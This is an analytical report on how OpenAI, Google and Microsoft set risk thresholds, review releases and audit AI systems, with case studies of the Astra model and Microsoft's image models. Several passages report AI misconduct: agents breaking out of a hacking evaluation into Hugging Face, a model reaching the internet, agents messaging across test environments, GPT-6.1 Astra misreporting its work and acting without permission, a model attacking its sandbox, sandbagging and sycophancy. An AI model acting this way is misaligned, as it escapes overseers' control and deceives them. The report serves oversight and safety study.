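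OpenAI comes closest to giving a number in its 2026 framework, which covers risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. That is a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework, so a reader who quotes only the older figure will overstate how severe a harm must be before OpenAI has any duty to assess it. Both figures describe the size of a harm, but not how likely it can be before the risk is unacceptable. If a release had a one in 100 chance per year of causing a $1 billion loss, the expected loss would be $10 million a year. At one in a million, it would be $1,000 a year. OpenAI could call either risk acceptable without contradicting its framework.

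The 2026 framework has three tiers for cyber offence. A Tier 1 model either offers little beyond public resources or gives technical help with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model removes the bottlenecks that keep small organisations from attacking at scale, which is similar to the definition of High. Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word. The tiers describe a model's ability more precisely, but they don't define how much risk is acceptable any more clearly than before.

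Google DeepMind defends leaving "acceptable" risk open to judgement. It argues that the science of assessing AI risk is young, so judgements will be partly subjective, and that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk to balance safety with innovation. This argument has some merit, because nobody has good data on how often a given model would lead to a catastrophe, and a precise figure could give false comfort. Most developers seem to agree. METR found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, but only xAI and Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Still, uncertainty about the risk is a poor reason not to publish a limit. A company could publish the highest probability of catastrophe it would tolerate, along with its own estimate and a wide range around it. Outsiders could then dispute the estimate, which they can't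 do with the word "acceptable".

### What a capability test can establish

OpenAI writes that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. This limit matters for reading any of OpenAI's results because the tests measure proxies. A model that can't solve practice problems in hacking probably can't break into a well-defended power company. If it solves them all, it may be a capable attacker, or it may have seen the answers in training, or the practice problems may lack the obstacles of a real network.

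OpenAI treats any single attempt to measure a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because users may later find better tools and techniques. On that view, a low score shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model. It can show that the model is below a capability threshold only if the testers tried about as hard as a real attacker would and left a margin for progress, and if the model did not underperform on purpose. OpenAI calls this deliberate underperformance sandbagging and lists it as an area for research.

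When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company can wait for proof that it has, or act as if it has unless the company can show otherwise. The second rule is better because a dangerous model may be in use before the proof arrives. OpenAI says it has followed this rule "out of an abundance of caution". An assessor can check whether a company follows it by looking at what the company did on the day it first became unsure.

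### The clause on rivals

Section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that area.

OpenAI reasons that such a release by a rival could significantly raise the risk of severe harm and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce that risk. If criminals can get the same help from another chatbot, OpenAI's refusals inconvenience security researchers and prevent few attacks. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI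 says it would stay more protective to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

That promise is a weak constraint. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. A third company could then cite OpenAI's lower standard as a reason to relax its own, and each company could argue that its step added little to a risk that was already high. Together, the steps could greatly increase the risk, even if each company's argument was correct when it made it.

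The reasoning also assumes that attackers can easily switch between models, but a rival's model may be expensive, slow, hard to obtain or soon withdrawn. The same capability may also do more damage in OpenAI's products because they reach so many people. The clause does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves or disappears. OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met the conditions, although the public acknowledgement would at least alert critics.

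The clause has drawn attention because it is explicit, but OpenAI can take rivals into account without it. Under section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group weighs the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and that section does not require it to acknowledge publicly how much weight it gave them. Google likewise considers whether other public models are as capable and have weaker protections, in which case its own release is "less likely to materially increase risk". Microsoft's moving baseline has a similar effect. Neither Google nor Microsoft promises to stay more protective than the rival. Section 4.3 is more demanding than these less explicit allowances, and an assessor should ask all three companies how far a competitor's model influenced a particular decision.

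### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI faced the hardest test of its framework in August 2026, with a model called Astra. In July, during a hacking evaluation, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was already tightening its research environments when it received Astra's results.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says OpenAI reached that conclusion the night before, based on evaluations over the previous few days and expert assessments. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations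 test the model.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads, though some Astra training that met the new requirements had continued. OpenAI gave both the Astra finding and its accidental break-in at Hugging Face as reasons. The slowdown therefore can't be attributed to the threshold alone, since the break-in was reason to slow down whatever the framework said.

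By 1 September OpenAI had moved from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents both weak and strong evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training. It built a new version from 20 more recent, high-severity flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test. Experts then had it test a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In the browser attack, opening a single file let the attacker run commands on the computer. The results of these expert-led tests are close to the Critical definition and are much better evidence than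 a perfect benchmark score.

In the same post, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It initially restricted the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

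OpenAI acted while it was still uncertain, told the public within a day, and accepted delays to its research, which is much more than most voluntary promises have produced. It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its framework's instruction for Critical models, which is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted only the work that fell short of its new controls. It could reply that those controls were the missing standard, and that on 7 August it had not yet determined that Astra was Critical. But the framework also calls for extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" that level, and OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model got there. It apparently designated and released Astra first. Without a published Critical standard that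 predates the decision, outsiders can confirm that OpenAI slowed down and strengthened its protections, but they can't measure those protections against a fixed standard.

The 1 September post also contains no results from the government agencies or safety organisations that OpenAI had said would test the model. The post's evidence for the threshold and the safeguards comes from OpenAI.

A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September, a configuration fault gave an internal research model limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September, which does not fit an 11-day halt that ended on 1 October. OpenAI paused because its containment had failed despite its August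 controls, not because a model had reached a capability threshold.

### Review gates and safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, brings these changes together. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The review before internal deployment matters most, because much of the earlier framework focused on public release. OpenAI had already introduced one for Astra, and its safety overview for that model reports an alignment evaluation that could block internal use.

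OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google already requires one when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, and defines it as an "assessable argument" that severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. The method comes from industries where failures kill people. The developer has to state the conclusion, the claims it depends on and the evidence for each, so that a reviewer can find the weakest part of the argument. An ordinary test report lists results, and readers have to draw the conclusion themselves.

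Astra's published results can illustrate how this would work. The main claim might be that the public can use Astra, with restricted cyber access, without an unacceptable risk of severe harm. OpenAI's framework suggests dividing that claim into one part about malicious users and another about a model that causes harm on its own.

For malicious users, one supporting claim would be that Astra refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, a large improvement on 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer is far from enough to complete an attack. Still, refusals alone clearly can't support the claim about malicious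 users. The case would also need evidence that monitoring catches persistent attackers in time and that the people with fuller access are trustworthy.

To test how a model behaves when acting on its own, OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and watched whether it would attack the surrounding systems as a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. A reviewer should ask how many tests there were, since zero attempts in 100 independent runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. They should also ask whether Astra could have recognised the simulation and behaved better because of it.

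A safety case can be well organized and still be wrong. Developers choose its claims and usually want it to show that the model is safe, so a reviewer has to look for routes to harm that it omits. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds limitations in how AI researchers have built safety cases so far and argues that they should learn from established practice in safety-critical fields. Its worked example covers biological and other weapons, as well as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Safety cases also go out of date. OpenAI's 2026 framework requires the company to record foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification, and a reviewer can check those conditions against what happens after release.

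Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's reviews can stop a model's release. Within a month of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new model was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business. Thezvi thought OpenAI's proposal for safety cases might not be enough, but would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

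Whether OpenAI does so will depend partly on who conducts the reviews. In the November post, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group was responsible for assessing the safeguards for every covered deployment.

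## Finding out who can stop a release

A safety review can prevent harm only if someone who sees a bad result has the power to act on it. It is hard to tell from the names of the review bodies at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI whether they have that power.

An assessor can sort these bodies by whether they advise, decide or oversee. Others are free to ignore an advisory body, but a release needs the approval of a body that decides. Bodies that oversee examine other people's decisions and can sometimes reverse them. An assessor can also ask what happens if a body's members do nothing. If the release has to wait, they can stop it by withholding approval. If it goes ahead, they must find out about a problem and intervene in time, which is much harder.

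The table applies these labels to what the companies have published about their own bodies.

| Company | Body | Role | Stated power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind | Decides | Approves model releases |
| Google | Application launch reviews | Unclear | Review products built on the models |
| Google | AGI Futures Council | Advises | None |
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI | Advises; power to refuse unclear | Reviews sensitive uses |
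| Microsoft | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | Decide | Make the final decision on frontier models |
| Microsoft | Responsible AI Council | Oversees | None over single releases |
| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee of the board | Oversees | None over single releases |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Advises | Recommends for or against |
| OpenAI | Chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates | Decides | Makes the final decision |
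| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board | Oversees | Can halt a release |

### Google's forums

The Launch Review forum has the clearest power to stop a release of any Google body. For the many applications built on its models, Google says only that it "reviews" launches through its launch software, central risk reviews by experts and several forums for particular kinds of application. It doesn't specify which of these can refuse a launch. An assessor looking at a Gemini feature, rather than a Gemini model, would first have to find out which route the feature took.

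The AGI Futures Council only advises, and it is the least involved in any particular release, although its members are the most senior. Some of them sit on the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and could presumably intervene as directors.

Google describes the Launch Review forum very briefly. It does not name the members, explain how they vote, identify an executive who could overrule them or disclose how many releases they have refused.

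Older evidence shows that Google's reviewers have turned projects down. Dave and Dastin of Reuters reported in *Money, mimicry and mind control* (2021) that Google's cloud division had declined to build a system to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to, because it might perpetuate racial and gender bias. They also reported that Google had blocked new features for analysing people's emotions. These refusals date from around 2020 and don't show how often today's forum refuses a model.

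### Microsoft's reviews

Microsoft began by setting up Aether, an AI ethics committee, in 2017 to advise its senior executives. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who helped lead the committee, said in 2018 that the company had cut off "significant sales" because of the committee's recommendations, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft is turning down some sales over AI ethics* (2018). An advisory body can therefore stop a sale if executives follow its advice.

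In 2019 Microsoft created the Office of Responsible AI, which runs the reviews of sensitive uses. The Responsible AI Council is above it and holds oversight meetings every quarter. Brad Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the Council, whose members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business. Those vice presidents can probably delay products in their own divisions, but Microsoft does not describe the Council as approving individual releases. The company's responsible AI leaders also meet regularly with the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee to give directors "visibility into progress".

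The first version of Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, gave the final decision on the most capable models to the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates. Microsoft says its 2026 revision did not change operational policy, so this is probably still the rule.

The three criteria for a sensitive use (life opportunities, injury and human rights) cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so a product team can't avoid a review by arguing that it didn't intend the harm. For example, a system that prioritises access to healthcare would meet the criteria, as would computer vision in public spaces that could restrict the right to assemble.

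Microsoft received more than 450 sensitive-use cases from July 2025 to June 2026, almost a quarter of the more than 1,900 it has processed since 2019. Nearly 30% of the year's cases were systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were for healthcare and life sciences. In the same 12 months, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through pre-release reviews, or about ten every working day.

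Microsoft writes that more than 30% of its sensitive-use cases involved agents or similar autonomy, but in a summary earlier in the same report, it applies a figure of 30% to the 2,500 generative AI reviews instead.

Microsoft's account of the reviews doesn't include how many cases reviewers refused, sent back or approved with conditions. Microsoft writes in one place that it "conducted" 2,500 reviews, and in another that teams submitted 2,500 cases "to receive guidance". Teams may or may not have had to follow that guidance.

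Even a count of refusals would be hard to interpret. A low number might mean that reviewers approve almost everything, or that teams drop their riskiest ideas before submitting them. It would be more useful to know how often reviewers imposed conditions and how often they checked that teams had met them. Dave and Dastin describe one conditional approval, in which Microsoft's reviewers let voice-imitation software go ahead with restrictions, including a check that the speaker had consented.

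### Following Copilot Cowork through the process

Copilot Cowork is an agent that sends emails, schedules meetings and carries out other tasks in an organisation's Microsoft 365 software. Microsoft says it needed a sensitive-use review because of its agentic capabilities. None of the three published criteria mentions agents, and Microsoft does not say which of them Cowork met. Treating autonomy as a reason for review seems sensible, but a team that read only the criteria might not realise it had to submit its product.

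The Sensitive Uses team worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team to identify the main risks: jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), prompt injection, harmful content, and inaccurate or unreliable work. The product team then ran its own evaluations. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" in these areas but gives no scores and does not say what the resistance was compared with.

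The product team also added safeguards. Cowork can use only the data and functions its user already has permission to use. It refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or to profile people by protected characteristics, it flags suspected prompt injections, and it labels its output as AI-assisted. It must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the initial instructions. That exception could be large, because somebody who asks Cowork to "deal with my inbox" may have authorised messages they would never have approved one at a time.

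Microsoft released Cowork to customers in its Frontier early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. The March date matters more for judging the review because the agent began working with real customers' emails and files then. Microsoft does not say when the review took place, who approved either release or whether the reviewers required any of the safeguards. An internal assessor should ask for the original submission, the reviewers' conditions and a dated approval, and check that the approval came before the March release.

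Microsoft's account of Copilot Health gives slightly more evidence that a review can affect a product. The Office of Responsible AI and the product team identified a risk that the service would answer without knowing enough about the user. The product team then designed the service to ask follow-up questions, though the team might have planned to do so anyway.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

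OpenAI is more explicit than Google or Microsoft about who can overrule whom. Appendix B of its Preparedness Framework defines the "leadership" that rules on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", in OpenAI's word.

Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them, so a member who regularly opposed releases might not be invited back. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. This has the advantage that one identifiable person is accountable for the decision, and the advisers can't hold up a release merely by failing to agree. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of its recommendations on capability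 levels and safeguards, with limits for highly sensitive information. If leadership overruled the group, some employees could find out, although the public might not.

The advisers also need people to test the models and write reports for them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

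### Can OpenAI's board committee halt a release?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, though the Preparedness Framework might suggest otherwise. The April 2025 version gives the committee "visibility" into the process and lets it review decisions and demand reports, but gives the board the power to reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, still refers readers to the appendix that sets out these powers.

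OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware give a clearer answer. The two states agreed, on certain conditions, not to object to OpenAI turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of its nonprofit. Under paragraph 11 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power.

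Paragraph 9 of the California agreement is potentially broader. It calls for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which sounds like a power to block them. In these decisions, committee members must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit has to notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute about the agreement. Google's and Microsoft's review bodies do not appear to have this kind of outside backing.

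The scope of the approval right is hard to determine because OpenAI has not published the contract. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocates who monitor the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a decision about "safety and security". The public release of a major model surely qualifies, but it is less clear whether a training run, internal use of a model or a Pentagon contract would.

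The best evidence of how the committee works in practice comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. He said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review, and had met no pushback. But as Not For Private Gain notes, he did not say when or why the committee used its powers. Since apparently nobody resisted, there is also no public example of the committee halting a release that OpenAI's leadership was determined to make.

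The committee can act only on what its members know. In May 2026, two months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, one of its teams noticed that agents in separate test environments were messaging one another. The advocates could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures. They also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has dedicated staff.

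Another weakness is the directors' limited independence. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, and Bret Taylor chairs both, according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement of a new director. The California agreement keeps Kolter off the company's board and required that, within a year, at least one more director serve only the nonprofit.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. The appointment therefore seems to fill the second place with about seven weeks to spare. (California's text asks for a "current" director, which a strict reader might take to mean somebody already on the board in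 October 2025.)

Christiano is unlikely to treat approvals as a formality. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of AI leading to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. Christiano also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable, and asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, OpenAI should publish the committee's approval contract and a list of the times the committee has delayed a model.

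### Designing an ethics board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices for a company that wants a board to restrain it: what the board should be responsible for, what legal structure it should have, who should sit on it, how it should make decisions and whether those should bind the company, and what resources it needs.

An internal committee can usually see more of a company's work than a separate organisation can, but the company can abolish it more easily. Meta made its Oversight Board, which rules on what users may post, a separate organisation and funded it through a trust with an initial $130 million. OpenAI's committee falls somewhere in between, because it belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company and an attorney general must be told about changes to the committee's powers.

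Choosing board members involves a similar trade-off. People who understand frontier models well have often worked for the companies that build them, as Christiano has. Outside critics may be more independent but may need help interpreting the technical evidence. Whoever appoints and removes members has a great deal of influence over the board, even if the members are independent when they join.

The most contested choice is probably whether the board's decisions should bind the company. Only a binding decision can stop executives who are determined to launch. But executives who fear a veto may tell the board less, and a poorly informed board could block useful products for bad reasons. A company can reduce that problem by making the board's decisions binding for a few clearly defined events, such as the first use of a new frontier model outside the company, and advisory for the rest. That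 would do more to prevent a dangerous release than a broad invitation to comment on ethics.

A board's access to information deserves as much attention as its formal power. A board needs the right to see test results and to question the testers without going through the managers who want to launch. It also needs staff with time to read what it receives.

### Three cases

The best-known failure is Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which the company announced in late March 2019. Its eight outside experts were to meet four times that year and advise on subjects such as facial recognition. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of James's views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, little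 more than a week after announcing it, as Piper reported for Vox in *Exclusive: Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019).

The choice of members caused the collapse, but the council's design had deeper problems. Google had created it alone and could end it with a single statement. The council was to meet four times a year and only give advice, so it could not have stopped a release even if everybody had admired its eight members.

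The joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft had the power to approve releases. However, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Roose reported his claim in the New York Times in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a "Reckless" Race for Dominance* (2024). Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4 but later confirmed that it had.

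OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. According to Hagey's *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), an employee stopped a director in a corridor after a long board meeting and asked whether the board knew about the breach. Altman had not mentioned it in the meeting. Hagey also recounts that Altman told directors the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features, but when director Helen Toner asked for proof, it turned out that the joint board had approved only one.

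To prevent the India test, the joint board needed a technical control that stopped engineers from sending a new model to real users until an approval was recorded in the system. More formal authority would not have prevented the test. The board also needed a definition of "release" that included small trials. The engineers may not have considered a test on a fraction of users in one country a release, but those users were still talking to a model that the board had not cleared.

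In the third case, OpenAI had a warning before release and went ahead anyway. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they had not specifically identified sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

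The Safety Advisory Group would probably not have caught this. The Preparedness Framework covers an incremental update if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and flattery is not one of the capabilities it tracks. OpenAI could therefore have had excellent checks for biological weapons risks and still had nobody with the authority to block an unhealthy change in ChatGPT's personality. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the metrics looked good.

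OpenAI seems to have kept that promise when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Its own researchers had raised concerns about the model, according to *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the delay publicly, but Jain's published remarks do not identify who made the decision. If Altman, the chief executive, made it, the delay is evidence of his judgement that month. If the Safety and Security Committee made it over his objections, the delay would be the first public proof that the committee can stop a release when it needs to.

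## Running an internal audit of an AI system

A committee that can stop a release needs evidence to decide whether to do so. One way to gather it is an algorithmic audit, a documented check of an AI system and its development against stated criteria. In an internal audit, the company's own employees do the checking. They can examine training data and unfinished models that outsiders rarely see, and they can do so before the product is released.

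*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a method for internal audits with five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google. Auditors check a system against the company's own principles, which the paper describes as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" work. The paper illustrates the method with two invented projects, a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and a tool that screens for child abuse. Because both projects are invented, the paper shows how an audit would work but offers no evidence that audited products do less harm.

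Microsoft has published a real example of safety work on two models, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, which generate images from written descriptions. It launched them in autumn 2025 and spring 2026. The safety work does not follow the five-stage method, and Microsoft does not call it an audit, but most of its steps correspond to parts of the method.

### Scoping and mapping

In the scoping stage, auditors establish what the system is for and whom it could harm. The product team gives them a requirements document and a statement of the principles that apply. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, with help from independent experts and people from marginalised groups. The intended use matters because an algorithm that is harmless when used to detect cats may be dangerous when used to detect tumours. Without a requirements document, the product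 team has probably not settled what the system is for, and could later explain away a bad result by saying that nobody was supposed to use the system that way.

Microsoft's development teams chose explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks for both image models. They did not include deceptive images of real people, although Microsoft warns elsewhere in the same report that criminals use AI for impersonation and deepfakes. Other teams may have covered this risk, since Microsoft is also working on watermarks for AI-generated content, but an auditor would still want a written reason for the omission.

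During mapping, auditors record who built each part of the system, interview them and review the history of earlier versions. Without a list of who is responsible for each part, the auditors will have no one to give their findings to. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a technique from safety engineering in which a team lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. For example, a false alarm from the child-abuse tool could separate a family, and a missed case could end in a child's death. The photo booth could fail to respond to people who smile differently, including some autistic people.

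The map for MAI-Image-2 has to cover more than the model. Microsoft built the model into Bing Image Creator and also offered it to developers through Foundry, its platform for building AI products. Each route has its own safeguards, so each needs its own tests.

### Collecting the documents

Auditors next work through a checklist of documents that the product team should already have. These include the model card and a datasheet, which describes what a dataset contains and how people collected it. The documents can reveal problems before anyone runs a test. For example, about 78% of the people in the photographs used for the hypothetical smile detector are 45 or younger, so auditors would know to test it on older faces. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no questions on checklists because people can tick a box without thinking. "How did you assess the risks?" is harder to answer carelessly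 than "Did you assess the risks?"

The documents an audit needs are often scattered across teams, and sometimes they were never written. The auditors can have the product team write a missing document, or write it themselves. The gap is still a finding, because the team either made its decisions without that information or can't prove that it had it. A reconstructed document should carry the date it was actually written, since its writer already knew how the product had turned out.

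Complete documentation can also mislead auditors. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, give the example of Equifax's major data breach in 2017. The company had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but attackers exploited known vulnerabilities that it had not patched. Auditors therefore need logs and interviews as well as policies.

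Microsoft filtered explicit violence and child sexual abuse imagery out of the training data so the models would be less likely to learn to depict them. It also published a model card and a data summary for MAI-Image-1. Its case study omits the number of images the filters removed and the share of harmful images they missed. An internal auditor should be able to find both figures in the filtering records. If nobody estimated the share missed, Microsoft can't know how well the filters worked.

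### Testing the system

The auditors run their own tests, beginning with the failures ranked most serious during the mapping stage. They try hostile and unusual inputs, then rate each risk high, medium or low by combining its likelihood with its severity. They should keep the prompts, settings and raw outputs, because without them nobody can repeat a test or tell whether a later fix worked.

Microsoft first tested MAI-Image-1 without its external filters, a good starting point because it shows how much the product's safety depends on them. Microsoft then switched on classifiers that screen both prompts and images, and tested the model on its own sets of adversarial prompts. It added detectors for borderline cases and ran a public benchmark. Finally, a child-safety review found that the model could add children to a scene when the user had not asked for them, such as when the prompt described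 people jumping on a trampoline. Microsoft made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless images.

MAI-Image-2 started with the same safeguards. Reviewers also looked through more than 2,000 images that the model had produced during private benchmarking.

| Check | What Microsoft reports | What an auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filtered for violence and child abuse imagery | Numbers removed and missed |
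| MAI-Image-1 without filters | "A limited set" of harmful outputs from hostile prompts | Number of prompts and failures |
| MAI-Image-1 with filters | "Strong baseline performance"; a "small subset" of outputs needed closer review | Failure rates with and without filters |
| Public benchmark | More images blocked; the rest "highly ambiguous" | The benchmark's name, and scores before and after the change |
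| Child-safety review | One minor risk; stricter filter; some false positives | Number of images checked; share wrongly blocked |
| Manual review of MAI-Image-2 | More than 2,000 images; "a very small number" potentially harmful | The number, and the reviewers' criteria |

The only substantial figure here is the size of the manual review, 2,000 images. Without the number of harmful images found, readers can't calculate the rate. Two harmful images would be a rate of 0.1%, and 20 would be 1%. Somebody could fairly call either count "a very small number", but a million images would include about 1,000 harmful ones at the first rate and about 10,000 at the second.

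Microsoft also reports that its safety system blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children, but this result is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If few of the benchmark prompts were designed to produce such content, the filter was barely tested. Microsoft describes one of the ambiguous images, a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy, which helps show where reviewers had doubts. A few more examples and a count of the ambiguous images would have been much more informative.

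### Deciding what to do with the results

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the test results with the principles they started from and update the risk analysis. They write a remediation plan with the engineers, because otherwise managers may hear the findings without anyone agreeing to fix the problems. They also gather the records into a design history file and a summary report. The next auditor needs the history file to reconstruct why the company accepted a risk.

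The hardest question at this stage is how well the system must perform. Engineers will want to know, for instance, how close its error rates for different groups must be. Raji and colleagues suggest borrowing the idea of a tolerable-risk threshold from safety engineering, but do not specify one. A company should set its threshold before testing, or the product team can declare almost any result acceptable. Microsoft rated MAI-Image-2's risk as "low" without publishing the threshold it used.

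Rejecting the system must also be a possible outcome of an audit. In the invented cases, the company could approve the photo booth after retraining the model on more varied faces and letting customers choose whether to use the smile trigger, but it might have to cancel the child-abuse screening tool.

Microsoft's model-level review concluded that the existing safeguards were enough for MAI-Image-2. But before the public preview on Foundry, centralised evaluations led the team to add more safeguards, including stricter filtering of images involving children. Foundry's customers could use the model in many more ways, which may explain the difference. Even so, this is the case's best evidence that another round of testing can change a product its developers already consider low-risk.

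### Product-team auditors or a separate audit function

Raji and colleagues use "internal audit" to mean a check by a company's own staff. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses the term more narrowly, as banks and listed companies do, to mean a permanent team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board of directors.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the three-lines-of-defence model to AI companies. Product managers and researchers are the first line, because they build the system and are responsible for managing its risks. Risk, legal and compliance staff are the second line, and they support and challenge the first. Internal audit is the third line. It checks the work of the other two and tells the board how far it can rely on that work.

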